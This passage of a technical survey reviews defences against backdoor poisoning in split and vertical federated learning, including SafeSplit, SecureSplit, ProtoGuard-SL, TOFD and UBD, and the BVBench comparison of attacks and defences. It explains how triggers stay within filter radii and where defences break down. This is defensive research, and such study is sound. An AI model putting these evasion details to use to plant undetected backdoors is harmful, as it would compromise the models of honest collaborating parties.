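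Abacha and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. One attack trained a clean model alongside the backdoored one and kept the two similar in every layer. Another transplanted a few backdoored layers into a clean model. Neither succeeded more than 2.6% of the time. An existing attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor also failed, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the share of honest clients that the defence flagged to 16%. The defence broke down as attackers approached a majority. On CIFAR-10, attack success was below 2% with up to 35% malicious clients, but rose to 15% when 40% were malicious and 75% when 45% were. The tests didn't include optimised triggers such as those of A3FL or DOPA. The defence also requires the server to see each client's update, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

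### Judging clients that train in turn

This kind of comparison works poorly when clients take turns, as in ordinary split learning, because each client starts from the model the previous one left. Suppose every client moves a weight halfway from its current value to 8. The first moves it from 0 to 4, the second from 4 to 6 and the third from 6 to 7. Their updates are 4, 2 and 1, even though all three are honest and may have identical data. A poisoned model also affects every client that trains after it, so the server has to detect it before the next client starts.

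SafeSplit, a defence by Rieger and colleagues, is for U-shaped split learning, where the server holds only the middle layers (the backbone). The server keeps the backbones from the last $N$ turns, where $N$ is the number of clients, and scores each on two tests.

The first test looks at how training changed the weights. The server applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keeps the slow ones:

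$$S_t=\mathrm{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t-B_{t-1})$$

Here $B_t$ is the backbone after turn $t$. Earlier research found that when networks learn something new, they mainly change these low frequencies first and the high frequencies later. A backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, so it should cause a large low-frequency change. The score is the sum of the distances from $S_t$ to its $N/2+1$ nearest neighbours.

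The second test measures how far the backbone turns, using the angle

$$\theta=\arccos\frac{B_t\cdot B_{t-1}}{\lVert B_t\rVert\,\lVert B_{t-1}\rVert}$$

A backbone that changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) rotates by 5.7 degrees, while one that changes from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0) doesn't rotate. The server compares these angles across the stored backbones and tracks how quickly the angles change from one turn to the next.

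A backbone passes if its scores on both tests are among the $N/2+1$ lowest. The server starts with the latest backbone and works backwards until it finds one that passes. The next client then continues from that backbone and its matching first and last layers. The server doesn't ban clients whose backbones it skips, so an honest client that fails once can contribute in the next round.

With ten clients, six backbones pass each test, so at least two always pass both. The other four fail that test even when nobody is attacking, and the server discards an honest client's work whenever its backbone fails either test. In an experiment without an attack, SafeSplit reduced main task accuracy from 69.3% to 66.6%, which Rieger and colleagues don't consider a significant drop.

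Two of the ten clients were malicious in the main tests. The striped-wall attack made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. The other triggers were small rectangles. Results are in per cent.

| Dataset and trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped wall | 66.6 | 62.7 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 66.6 | 66.4 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
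| MNIST, rectangle | 98.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 83.0 | 84.6 | 79.8 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 76.8 | 76.5 | 93.3 | 0.1 |
| Traffic signs, rectangle | 58.0 | 63.7 | 30.0 | 0.6 |

The 0.3% for the rectangle on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly low, because Rieger and colleagues found elsewhere that a model without a backdoor misclassified 10.5% of images with a red rectangle as the target class.

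The SafeSplit paper adapted Krum, FreqFed (which, like SafeSplit, is frequency-based), and a combination of noise and size limits to split learning, but none stopped the striped-wall attack. It also tested attackers who had access to the server's backbone, which a real client wouldn't have, and who could add a penalty to their training loss for failing one or both of SafeSplit's tests. SafeSplit still reduced their success rate to 0%. An attempt to hide the backdoor in the client's last layers, which the server can't see, failed even without a defence.

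SafeSplit works only if most clients are honest. *ZORRO* (2025) moves the check to the clients, who look for poisoned changes in the frequency domain before passing a model on. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. According to *ZORRO*, the method can detect poisoned updates no matter how many clients are malicious.

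### Filtering embeddings

*SecureSplit* and *ProtoGuard-SL* describe filters for vertical federated learning that remove suspicious embeddings before the top model trains on them.

#### SecureSplit: one centre for all samples

A trigger like VILLAIN's stays within the normal variation of an embedding, so poisoned and clean embeddings overlap. SecureSplit first tries to separate them. It joins the parties' embeddings and compresses them to two dimensions with UMAP, which keeps neighbouring points close together. It then expands the result back to the original number of dimensions with a polynomial transformation, which multiplies features together and so enlarges small differences.

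The active party next finds the median of each coordinate and the smallest radius $R$ around this centre that contains half of the embeddings. Keeping only these would discard many clean samples, so it enlarges the radius:

$$R'=R\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha+\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and $\alpha$ is 1.5 by default. With $R=2$, the new radius is 3 when $\sigma=0.5$ but only 2.2 when $\sigma=8.5$. The radius is smaller at the larger variance because a large variance may be a sign of poisoning. The active party discards everything outside the new radius.

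The transformation seems to be essential. Against VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, the full method left an attack success rate of 6%. The rate was 61% when the defence kept the half of the untransformed embeddings closest to the median, and 19% when it split the transformed embeddings into groups with K-means.

It is less clear why the filter doesn't remove whole classes. In a ten-class task, clean embeddings tend to form a separate group for each class, and a single centre could be close to some groups and far from others. Yet accuracy stayed the same or rose in nearly every published test.

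#### ProtoGuard-SL: a centre for each class

ProtoGuard-SL avoids this problem by comparing each embedding only with others that have the same label. The active party takes the coordinate-wise median of each class's embeddings as its prototype, $p_c$. It then describes every embedding $E_k$ by its similarity to all $C$ prototypes, and measures how far this description is from the median description for its class, $\mu_{y_k}$:

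$$v_k=\big(\cos(E_k,p_1),\dots,\cos(E_k,p_C)\big),\qquad s_k=\lVert v_k-\mu_{y_k}\rVert$$

Suppose a typical plane embedding has similarities of (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) to the prototypes for dogs, planes and ships. An embedding labelled "plane" with similarities of (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) deviates by 0.42 and looks suspicious. This could happen if an attacker had replaced its half of the plane image with half of a dog image.

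The active party then ranks the deviations within each class and discards those with a rank-based score of $\alpha$ or less. The default of $\alpha=0.5$ discards about half of every class, whether or not there is an attack. With 99 planes, for example, it keeps the 50 with the smallest deviations.

Such a severe threshold may be necessary because the attacker poisoned 5% of samples. If these all belonged to the target class, as VILLAIN intends, they made up half of that class on CIFAR-10. Discarding 30% of each class ($\alpha=0.3$) would then leave many poisoned samples, and VILLAIN still succeeded 68% of the time at that setting. With $\alpha=0.9$, the attack failed but accuracy fell to 57%. The best threshold may therefore depend on how many samples the attacker poisons, which the active party doesn't know.

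The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. Both sets of tests used four clients, one of them malicious, but the poisoning rate was 1% for SecureSplit and 5% for ProtoGuard-SL. BadVFL is the attack by Naseri and colleagues.

| Defence and attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureSplit, VILLAIN | 84 | 85 | 76 | 6 |
| SecureSplit, triggers on samples found by Fu and colleagues' label inference | 82 | 85 | 72 | 5 |
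| SecureSplit, BadVFL | 80 | 85 | 47 | 4 |
| SecureSplit, attack by He and colleagues | 83 | 83 | 72 | 7 |
| SecureSplit, attacker who knows the defence | 83 | 87 | 79 | 8 |
| ProtoGuard-SL, VILLAIN | 80 | 83 | 92 | 6 |
| ProtoGuard-SL, attack by He and colleagues | 77 | 85 | 95 | 5 |
| ProtoGuard-SL, BadVFL | 79 | 84 | 89 | 3 |

SecureSplit also kept attack success below 10% on its other datasets (MNIST, CINIC-10 and ImageNette), as did ProtoGuard-SL on its other datasets (house numbers and bank records). VFLIP, an earlier defence that reconstructs abnormal embeddings, left success rates of 9–17% on CIFAR-10 in SecureSplit's tests and 28–35% in ProtoGuard-SL's.

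The attacker who knows SecureSplit uses binary search to find the strongest trigger that stays inside the filter's radius. With three malicious clients out of eight, this attack reached a 14% success rate, the highest against SecureSplit in that test. It adjusts only the trigger's strength, so an attacker who also optimised the trigger's pattern to stay near the centre after the transformation might do better. The main experiments on ProtoGuard-SL didn't include an attacker who knew the defence.

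*SecureSplit* also tests both defences in U-shaped split learning, with the client numbers and attack that Rieger and colleagues used. The attack succeeded 15–32% of the time against SafeSplit, compared with under 5% in SafeSplit's original tests, and 4–8% of the time against SecureSplit. This is a reason to doubt that SafeSplit's near-zero results carry over to other set-ups, although the researchers who reran the test have a competing method.

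#### TOFD: filtering and decoupling in SplitFed

In SplitFed, filtering embeddings isn't enough, because a malicious client can also affect the shared lower layers through its weights. Xie, Huang and Lyu (2026), in *TOFD*, combine a filter with a change to the server's training objective. The main server receives embeddings with their labels and proceeds as follows:

1. For each class, it compares the distribution of each client's embeddings with a stored distribution of embeddings that it previously accepted. Clients with unusually large distances become suspects.
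2. It gives suspects a second chance. Suppose that removing any one trusted client shifts the trusted group's distribution by at most 0.3. A suspect whose embeddings would shift it by 0.2 joins the group, but one that would shift it by 0.5 does not.
3. For the remaining suspects, it discards only outlying samples of the affected class, and keeps the rest.
4. It trains a separate model on the discarded samples, then trains its own layers to classify accepted samples correctly while disagreeing with that model on the discarded ones.

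The last step, feature decoupling, is meant to stop the server's layers from using patterns that the attack introduced. It contributed little in a test on unevenly divided MNIST data, where accuracy was 81.8% with the full method and 80.0% without decoupling. Accuracy fell to 71.5% when all of a suspect's samples were discarded instead of only the outliers.

In this test, 20 of 100 clients poisoned both their inputs and their embeddings. Plain averaging reached 10.7% accuracy and Krum 72.9%. Xie, Huang and Lyu also tested an attacker who kept its changes small enough to pass the second step. This attack lowered accuracy, but the method still outperformed the strongest alternatives on all five datasets.

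These attacks aimed to damage the model in general, and the tests measured accuracy rather than attack success rate, so the results don't show how well the method would stop a backdoor.

### Repairing the finished top model

An active party can also wait until training is over. UBD, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, estimates the trigger from stored embeddings and then retrains the top model to ignore it. The active party needs the embeddings and labels from training, plus a clean validation set, which in the experiments was 5% of the training data. It treats each class in turn as a possible target:

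1. It takes the training samples of that class that the model classifies correctly and uses K-means to split their embeddings into two groups. It assumes that the smaller group contains the poisoned samples.
2. It subtracts the average embedding of clean validation samples in that class from the average of the smaller group. The difference, $\hat\delta$, is its estimate of the trigger.
3. It adds $\hat\delta$ to validation embeddings from all other classes and counts how many the model now assigns to the class it is testing.

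The class with the highest count is the suspected target. For example, if clean planes have an average embedding of (2, 1) and the smaller group averages (2, 5), the estimated trigger is the difference, (0, 4). If adding (0, 4) turns most dogs and ships into planes, the model probably has a backdoor for planes. Averaging works especially well against VILLAIN because that attack adds nearly the same vector to every poisoned embedding.

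The active party then retrains the top model on the validation embeddings $H$, without changing any bottom model. Besides the usual loss on clean embeddings, it minimises

$$-\log\big(1-p_t(H+\hat\delta)\big)-\log p_y(H+\hat\delta)$$

where $p_t$ and $p_y$ are the predicted probabilities of the suspected target and the true class. (The full loss also lowers the most likely wrong class.) This resembles the attacker's own objective with the true label in place of the target. A further penalty keeps the average and variance of the signals in the top model's normalisation layers close to their values in training.

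The table compares UBD with DP-SGD, which limits the size of gradients and adds random noise to them. The tests used two parties. Each cell gives main task accuracy followed by attack success, both in per cent.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | DP-SGD | UBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, label replacement | 73.5 / 94.1 | 67.7 / 16.8 | 76.5 / 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VILLAIN | 82.5 / 99.8 | 77.8 / 22.6 | 82.5 / 1.4 |
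| NUS-WIDE, label replacement | 87.1 / 95.9 | 73.9 / 2.8 | 84.2 / 4.9 |
| NUS-WIDE, VILLAIN | 85.8 / 100.0 | 87.4 / 100.0 | 85.6 / 2.2 |
| CINIC-10, label replacement | 61.1 / 88.2 | 60.7 / 47.5 | 65.6 / 10.8 |
| CINIC-10, VILLAIN | 75.2 / 99.9 | 57.9 / 100.0 | 71.7 / 5.7 |
| ImageNette, label replacement | 59.7 / 93.9 | 61.3 / 87.2 | 61.4 / 0.0 |
| ImageNette, VILLAIN | 73.2 / 100.0 | 69.3 / 99.8 | 72.2 / 0.0 |

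UBD found all the samples poisoned by the VILLAIN attack on three datasets, but on CINIC-10 it found only 53% and wrongly flagged 44% of the clean ones, little better than guessing. The attack's success rate still fell to 5.7%. Either a rough estimate of the trigger is enough to weaken the attack, or retraining on clean data removes part of the backdoor anyway.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about UBD. Such an attacker might use several triggers for the same class, so that the poisoned embeddings no longer form one group with a useful average.

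### Hiding the labels in the gradients

The active party can also hinder label inference by making the gradients it returns less informative, for example by adding noise. In the toy model of VILLAIN, the swap changed the gradient size from 0.029 to 0.018 for a plane and from 0.018 to 0.5 for a dog. If noise adds 0.1 to the second measurement for the plane and to the first for the dog, the ratios of second to first become 4.1 and 4.2, and the attacker can no longer tell the two apart.

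The drawback is that honest parties also train on the noisy gradients. In the UBD experiments, DP-SGD reduced the success of label replacement on NUS-WIDE from 96% to 3%, but accuracy fell by 13 points. On CINIC-10, it lowered accuracy under VILLAIN by 17 points, and the attack still succeeded almost every time. Noise also can't hide labels from an attacker who already knows them or infers them from its own features, as in the attack by Lee and colleagues.

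Gradient pruning sets the entries with the smallest magnitudes to zero. For example, keeping the larger half of (−0.8, 0.05, 0.3, −0.02) gives (−0.8, 0, 0.3, 0). This removes details that could help an attacker sort samples into classes, but it barely affects VILLAIN's test, because the gradient's length changes only from 0.856 to 0.854. Pruning is even less useful with a fixed top model that adds the parties' outputs. The one negative entry, which reveals the label, is as large in magnitude as all the others combined, so it would remain even if the active party kept only one entry. Heavy pruning also removes small corrections that honest parties' bottom models may need.

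## What happened when attacks and defences were tested under the same conditions

Researchers tested their attacks on vertical federated learning using different networks, datasets and numbers of parties, so the attacks can't be ranked from the published results. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues released BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine attacks and eight defences in a common set-up. Most of the attacks did much worse than their designers had reported, and most of the defences either largely failed to stop the attacks or damaged the model.

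### The common set-up

Most earlier tests used CIFAR-10. Researchers cut each photograph into pieces and gave one piece to each party, which is not how real companies divide data. Public datasets with real divisions are hard to find, which *MARS-VFL*, a general benchmark for vertical federated learning, attributes to privacy concerns. BVBench takes two datasets from *MARS-VFL* and three from another general benchmark, *VertiBench* (2023), and keeps CIFAR-10 for reference.

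| Dataset | Data | Parties | Classes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, split artificially | 2 | 10 | 60,000 |
| Satellite | Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KUHAR | Motion-sensor readings of human activities | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and tabular data | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
| Vehicle | Sensor readings | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
| NUS-WIDE | Features of tagged photographs | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |

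Zhao and colleagues trained each model for 50 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. The top model had two layers. For the attacks and defences, they mostly used the original designers' settings. Where those settings differed between datasets, they used the CIFAR-10 settings for every dataset, and they chose any missing settings through a small search on CIFAR-10.

### How the attacks did

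The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Earlier sections covered eight of the nine attacks, including BackSplitVFL (He, Shen and colleagues) and HijackVFL (Qiu and colleagues). The ninth, BAEVFL, comes from *Backdoor Attack on Encryption-Protected Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
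|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackSplitVFL | Embedding | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | Embedding | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 99.97 |
| PMP | Embedding | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| HijackVFL | Embedding | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| VILLAIN | Embedding | 9.99 | 15.1 | 0.04 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |
| LFBA | Input | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
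| BadVFL (Xuan) | Input | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| BadVFL (Naseri) | Input | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |
| BAEVFL | Input | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| *A trigger with no effect* | – | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

The last row follows from how Zhao and colleagues measure success. They include samples of the target class and average over all targets, so a trigger that changes nothing scores one divided by the number of classes. VILLAIN's 9.99% on CIFAR-10 is no better than this baseline, which is 10% for ten classes.

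The same rule inflates scores on datasets with few classes. If every sample of the target class keeps its label, a score of $a$ with $C$ classes corresponds to a success rate on the other classes of

$$\frac{Ca-1}{C-1}$$

BackSplitVFL's 82% on NUS-WIDE then becomes 64%, while its 88% on CIFAR-10 only falls to 87%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack was consistently strong, which is fair for eight of the nine. The BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues, for example, ranged from 7% on KUHAR to 99% on NUS-WIDE. BackSplitVFL is a possible exception, because it scored at least 72% on every dataset, or at least 64% after the correction above.

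Several attacks also visibly damaged performance on the main task. On KUHAR, five of the nine attacks reduced main task accuracy (measured as macro-F1) from 63% to 41% or less. VILLAIN seems to have broken this model without planting a backdoor. It reduced accuracy to 12%, and its success rate was 0.04%, far below that of a trigger with no effect. With its trigger present, the model hardly ever chose the target class, even for samples that belonged to it.

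### What success depended on

On Satellite, where the attacker is one of 16 parties, all four attacks with input triggers scored about the same as a trigger with no effect, or lower. BackSplitVFL and LMP, which use embedding triggers, scored 100% and 69%. This fits the idea that an input trigger weakens as it passes through the bottom model. But on Vehicle, which has two parties, two attacks with input triggers, LFBA and Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL, did better than BackSplitVFL.

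Zhao and colleagues also attacked each class of Satellite in turn, and nearly every attack did best when the target was the most common class. This bias grew when the attacker planted a trigger for every class at once, and BackSplitVFL then succeeded only on the most common one. One possible reason is that a classifier trained on uneven data tends to predict the most common class when the input doesn't clearly indicate another. A trigger that only disrupted the classification would then look like a successful backdoor for that class. Sending random embeddings of the same size would show how much of the success comes from such disruption.

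Better labels did not always help, since LFBA failed on Satellite even with the true labels. Label inference from gradients may be more stable than Zhao and colleagues' tests suggest. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), a gradient-based method was about equally accurate early in training and after training ended.

Some attacks' success rates changed drastically from one epoch to the next, and BAEVFL's also varied with the random seed. Its success on Vehicle fell from 100% to 0% between two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later, so a researcher who stopped training at the right epoch could report 100% success. BAEVFL's average of 33.3% on Vehicle might come from similar extremes, because a trigger that always led to the same one of the three classes, whichever class the attacker wanted, would score exactly that. Zhao and colleagues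 recommend reporting the mean and variance over seeds and epochs, but their own main comparison gives one figure per attack and dataset.

Another test on NUS-WIDE included two attackers among the five parties. Their success rate was well above a single attacker's when both targeted the same class, but fell sharply when they targeted different classes. NUS-WIDE has only two classes in this test, so attackers with different targets were pushing every prediction in opposite directions. The conflict might be milder with more classes.

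### Successful attacks were easy to detect

Zhao and colleagues tested how well the active party could recognise triggered embeddings using only the size of their largest element. Let $r$ be that size and $F(r)$ the share of the party's training embeddings with a smaller one. The score is

$$S=\min\big(1,\ 2(1-F(r))\big)$$

An embedding of typical size scores 1. An embedding whose largest element exceeds that of 99% of the training embeddings scores 0.02, which makes it suspicious.

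The ROC-AUC measures how well the score separates triggered from clean embeddings. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered embedding looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It was close to 1 for effective attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks with a success rate below 20%. The active party doesn't need to know the true class of a new sample, because results with a single reference distribution for all classes correlated at 0.98 with results that used a separate one for each class.

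This is a weakness of the existing attacks, even BackSplitVFL and VILLAIN, which limit the size of their triggers to avoid detection. Less obvious backdoors may still be possible, because most of the nine attacks place no limit on the embedding and none was designed to evade this score.

A detector with a high ROC-AUC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose it flags every triggered embedding and 1% of clean ones. If one query in 1,000 carries a trigger, the active party will investigate about ten clean queries for each triggered one.

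Shrinking a large embedding may not remove the backdoor, even if the embedding's size makes it detectable. One of the eight defences normalises embeddings, which limits their size, but on Vehicle it left the average attack success rate at 74%, the same as without a defence. Normalising changes an embedding's length but can leave its direction intact, and the top model's output may depend mainly on direction.

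### What the defences cost

Four of the defences are specific to vertical federated learning. VFLIP and UBD appeared earlier. VFLMonitor uses each party's most likely classes to look for suspicious samples. GBD comes from *General Test-Time Backdoor Detection in Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The other four are general techniques: pruning gradients, adding noise to gradients, normalising embeddings and dropping parts of embeddings.

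Each cell gives main task accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results over all nine attacks and all target classes.

| Defence | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 / 37 | 63 / 20 | 42 / 49 | 84 / 74 | 78 / 83 |
| VFLIP | 19 / 31 | 0 / 6 | 5 / 24 | 22 / 34 | 42 / 50 |
| VFLMonitor | 56 / 31 | 26 / 7 | 25 / 25 | 63 / 29 | 77 / 60 |
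| UBD | 66 / 36 | 51 / 22 | 40 / 50 | 83 / 72 | 77 / 72 |
| GBD | 61 / 21 | 60 / 15 | 41 / 30 | 81 / 38 | 74 / 72 |
| Gradient pruning | 60 / 35 | 59 / 20 | 36 / 39 | 85 / 67 | 79 / 79 |
| Gradient noise | 41 / 34 | 41 / 16 | 14 / 24 | 83 / 57 | 76 / 54 |
| Embedding normalisation | 55 / 33 | 58 / 14 | 43 / 48 | 85 / 74 | 77 / 54 |
| Embedding dropout | 68 / 36 | 27 / 17 | 47 / 45 | 85 / 75 | 79 / 78 |

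VFLIP greatly reduced attack success but made the model nearly useless. On KUHAR, accuracy fell from 63% to 0.3%. UBD preserved accuracy on most datasets but barely weakened the attacks. GBD was the best compromise, and on Vehicle it halved the average attack success rate while lowering accuracy by less than 3 points.

The averages include attacks that failed even without a defence, so they can't show whether a defence stops the strong ones. On KUHAR, only BackSplitVFL, LMP and PMP had much effect before any defence was applied.

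#### Why VFLIP failed

VFLIP's results look like those of a model that nearly always gives the same answer. On NUS-WIDE, it had a macro-F1 of 42% and an attack success rate of 50%. A model that always chose the more common class in a two-class task would get the same figures if 72% of the samples belonged to that class. VFLIP's accuracy on triggered samples was also 42%. On Satellite, VFLIP reduced attack success to below 10% for three of the four target classes but raised it for the most common class, as would happen if the model mostly chose that class.

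The original tests in *VFLIP* gave very different results. The defence reduced average attack success from 84% to 8%, and with four parties it lowered accuracy by about 2 to 3 points. The way VFLIP works may partly explain the difference. It trains an autoencoder to predict each party's embedding separately from each other party's embedding. Each prediction that is too far from the actual embedding counts as one vote against that embedding. The active party removes an embedding when the votes against it exceed half the number of parties, then reconstructs all the embeddings from those that remain.

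VFLIP's published rule removes an embedding only if it receives more than one vote. KUHAR and Vehicle are each split between two parties, so an embedding can receive at most one vote and the rule can't flag either party. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that VFLIP detected attacks well on Vehicle, so they presumably adapted the rule. The reconstruction step applies to every sample, whether or not the vote flags anything, so an autoencoder that predicts embeddings badly would make ordinary predictions worse too. That could easily happen when the parties hold very different kinds of data, which have much less in common than two halves of a photograph.

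#### Restoring the correct answer

A defence can block an attack without restoring the correct prediction. If a triggered sample's correct label is "dog" and the attacker wants "plane", a defence that changes the prediction to "ship" reduces attack success, but the model is still wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on triggered samples, which they call utility recovery.

On Vehicle, VFLMonitor reduced attack success from 74% to 29%, but the model scored only 32% on triggered samples, compared with 63% on clean ones. With no defence, it scored 36% on triggered samples, and all four specialised defences lowered that score. Gradient noise, a much simpler method, gave the highest score, 54%.

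Zhao and colleagues write that no defence restored accuracy on triggered samples to near the model's normal level, but their NUS-WIDE results are more encouraging. Accuracy was 73% on triggered samples and 77% on clean ones with VFLMonitor, and 72% and 76% with gradient noise. Without a defence, accuracy on triggered samples was 49%. A defence that only detects attacks can also be useful if the active party can have a person review flagged cases, as an insurer could with a suspicious application.

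#### What the defender has to know

Zhao and colleagues hold defences to the same standard as attacks. They argue that all four specialised defences rely, explicitly or implicitly, on embeddings known to be clean, which an active party wouldn't have. UBD clearly relies on them, because it needs a clean validation set. This reliance is less obvious in VFLIP, whose autoencoder trains on embeddings saved from the poisoned training run. *VFLIP* reports stable results even when the attacker poisoned far more than the default share.

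The defences also depended on settings that the active party couldn't choose in advance. VFLMonitor's balance between catching attacks and raising false alarms changed drastically with the number of likely classes it considered for each party. Colluding attackers weakened the defences further, and their attacks succeeded about as often as they did with no defence. When two attackers had different targets, VFLIP sometimes suppressed one backdoor and made the other more successful.

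### Would a passive party know the task?

Zhao and colleagues argue both that the attacks have low success rates and that they need information a passive party wouldn't have. All nine attacks need some knowledge of the target class, the full set of classes or the model's predictions, and the active party doesn't have to share any of it.

Zhao and colleagues define a practical threat model in which the attacker knows nothing about the task. They conclude that no existing attack is feasible under this model, even LFBA, which Shen and colleagues call label-free.

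The conclusion follows from the definition, so its relevance depends on how often the definition fits. In many commercial partnerships, the model's purpose is easy to guess. Bai and colleagues give credit evaluation and online advertising as typical uses, with a few large companies taking part. A telecommunications company that supplies billing data to a bank for credit checks will have a good idea of what the model predicts. Even in Zhao and colleagues' example, a wearable maker working with an insurer could guess that one of the classes means "high risk".

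An attacker who knows the task but has no labels may still be able to get one. The matching protocol tells the wearable maker which customers it shares with the insurer. If one of them is an employee whom the insurer has turned down, and the model learns to predict that decision, the attacker has a labelled sample. *Is the Trigger Essential?* argues that parties work together on training objectives and usually exchange a few examples before training starts. It offers no evidence for this, and practice probably varies.

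The attacker may also learn from predictions. Bai and colleagues note that the active party may return predicted labels to users once the model is running, which would let the attacker check whether the backdoor works. Zhao and colleagues rely on similar feedback when they suggest that an attacker could give each group of samples its own trigger and watch the responses. This fits their threat model if the attacker sees outcomes but not probabilities. For example, the wearable maker might learn that a customer got a policy, but not that the model was 73% confident. HijackVFL would still fail because its search needs the probabilities.

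The claim that "no existing attack is feasible" is therefore too strong for a two-class task between companies that know each other's business. It is more convincing for a task with many classes, such as the 18 in KUHAR, or for a project that the active party keeps secret. BackSplitVFL and LMP, the two attacks with the best results, both need several labels, so an attacker with only one label shouldn't expect to match their scores.

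### Did the common set-up favour some attacks?

Testing attacks under the same conditions removes one kind of unfairness, but those conditions may suit some attacks better than others. VILLAIN is the clearest example, and the table shows its success rate on CIFAR-10 in several tests.

| Test | Parties | Attacker's bottom model | Layers in top model | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2 | VGG16 | 3 | 98.7 |
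| Bai and colleagues | 4 | VGG16 | 3 | 98.6 |
| *VFLIP* | 4 | VGG19 | 3 | 87.0 |
| *ProtoGuard-SL* | 4 | 4-layer fully connected network | 3 | 92 |
| *Is the Trigger Essential?* | 4 passive | 4-layer convolutional network | 1 | 7.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 | ResNet18 | 2 | 9.99 |

Other groups have made VILLAIN work. It probably failed in *Is the Trigger Essential?* because only about 21% of the inferred labels were correct. With two parties on CIFAR-10, VILLAIN easily beat BackSplitVFL in that paper but lost to it by a wide margin in BVBench, so neither experiment settles which attack is stronger.

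The optimiser may be part of the explanation. Bai and colleagues trained with plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, whereas BVBench uses Adam at 0.001. VILLAIN relies on raising and then lowering the attacker's learning rate, and a schedule that works with one optimiser may not work with the other. BackSplitVFL's designers used Adam at 0.001, as BVBench does. But the optimiser can't explain everything, because LFBA still scored only 26% on CIFAR-10 even though its designers used the same optimiser, learning rate and bottom model as BVBench.

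Errors in the new code could also explain the different results. More than half of the earlier works provide no official code, so Zhao and colleagues had to rebuild some methods from their descriptions. When their results didn't match the published ones, they asked the original researchers for help. The loss of accuracy on KUHAR under VILLAIN may be a sign of such an error, because Bai and colleagues found almost no loss on any of their six datasets.

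Zhao and colleagues have a reasonable case for fixed settings. A real attacker can't tune an attack on the victim's data without seeing whether it works, so results without tuning may be close to what it would get. But the attacker controls its own half of the training, and Bai and colleagues point out that the active party can't easily check which learning rate a passive party uses. An attacker who knew that VILLAIN needs gradient descent could use it for its own bottom model, whatever the parties had agreed. BVBench's low scores are therefore better evidence that an attack is fragile than that it is harmless.

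The five realistic datasets also cover only a few ways of dividing features. *VertiBench* describes a division by how much each party's features contribute to predictions and how strongly the parties' features are correlated. Both should matter to an attacker. An attacker whose features are nearly irrelevant has little influence over the top model, and *Is the Trigger Essential?* reports this as a limitation of its own attack.

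BVBench doesn't test gradient replacement, label replacement, TECB, the universal adversarial backdoor, the triggerless attack or the cooperative attack by Lee and colleagues. It also omits *HASSLE* (2025), a hijacking attack that uses self-supervised learning, and LR-BA, which Gu and Bai introduced in *LR-BA: Backdoor Attack Against Vertical Federated Learning Using Local Latent Representations* (2023). In LR-BA, the attacker generates its trigger with a surrogate of the top model. BVBench also leaves out the defences SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL. Nobody has yet run either of them against BackSplitVFL on BVBench's realistic datasets, where that attack was strongest.
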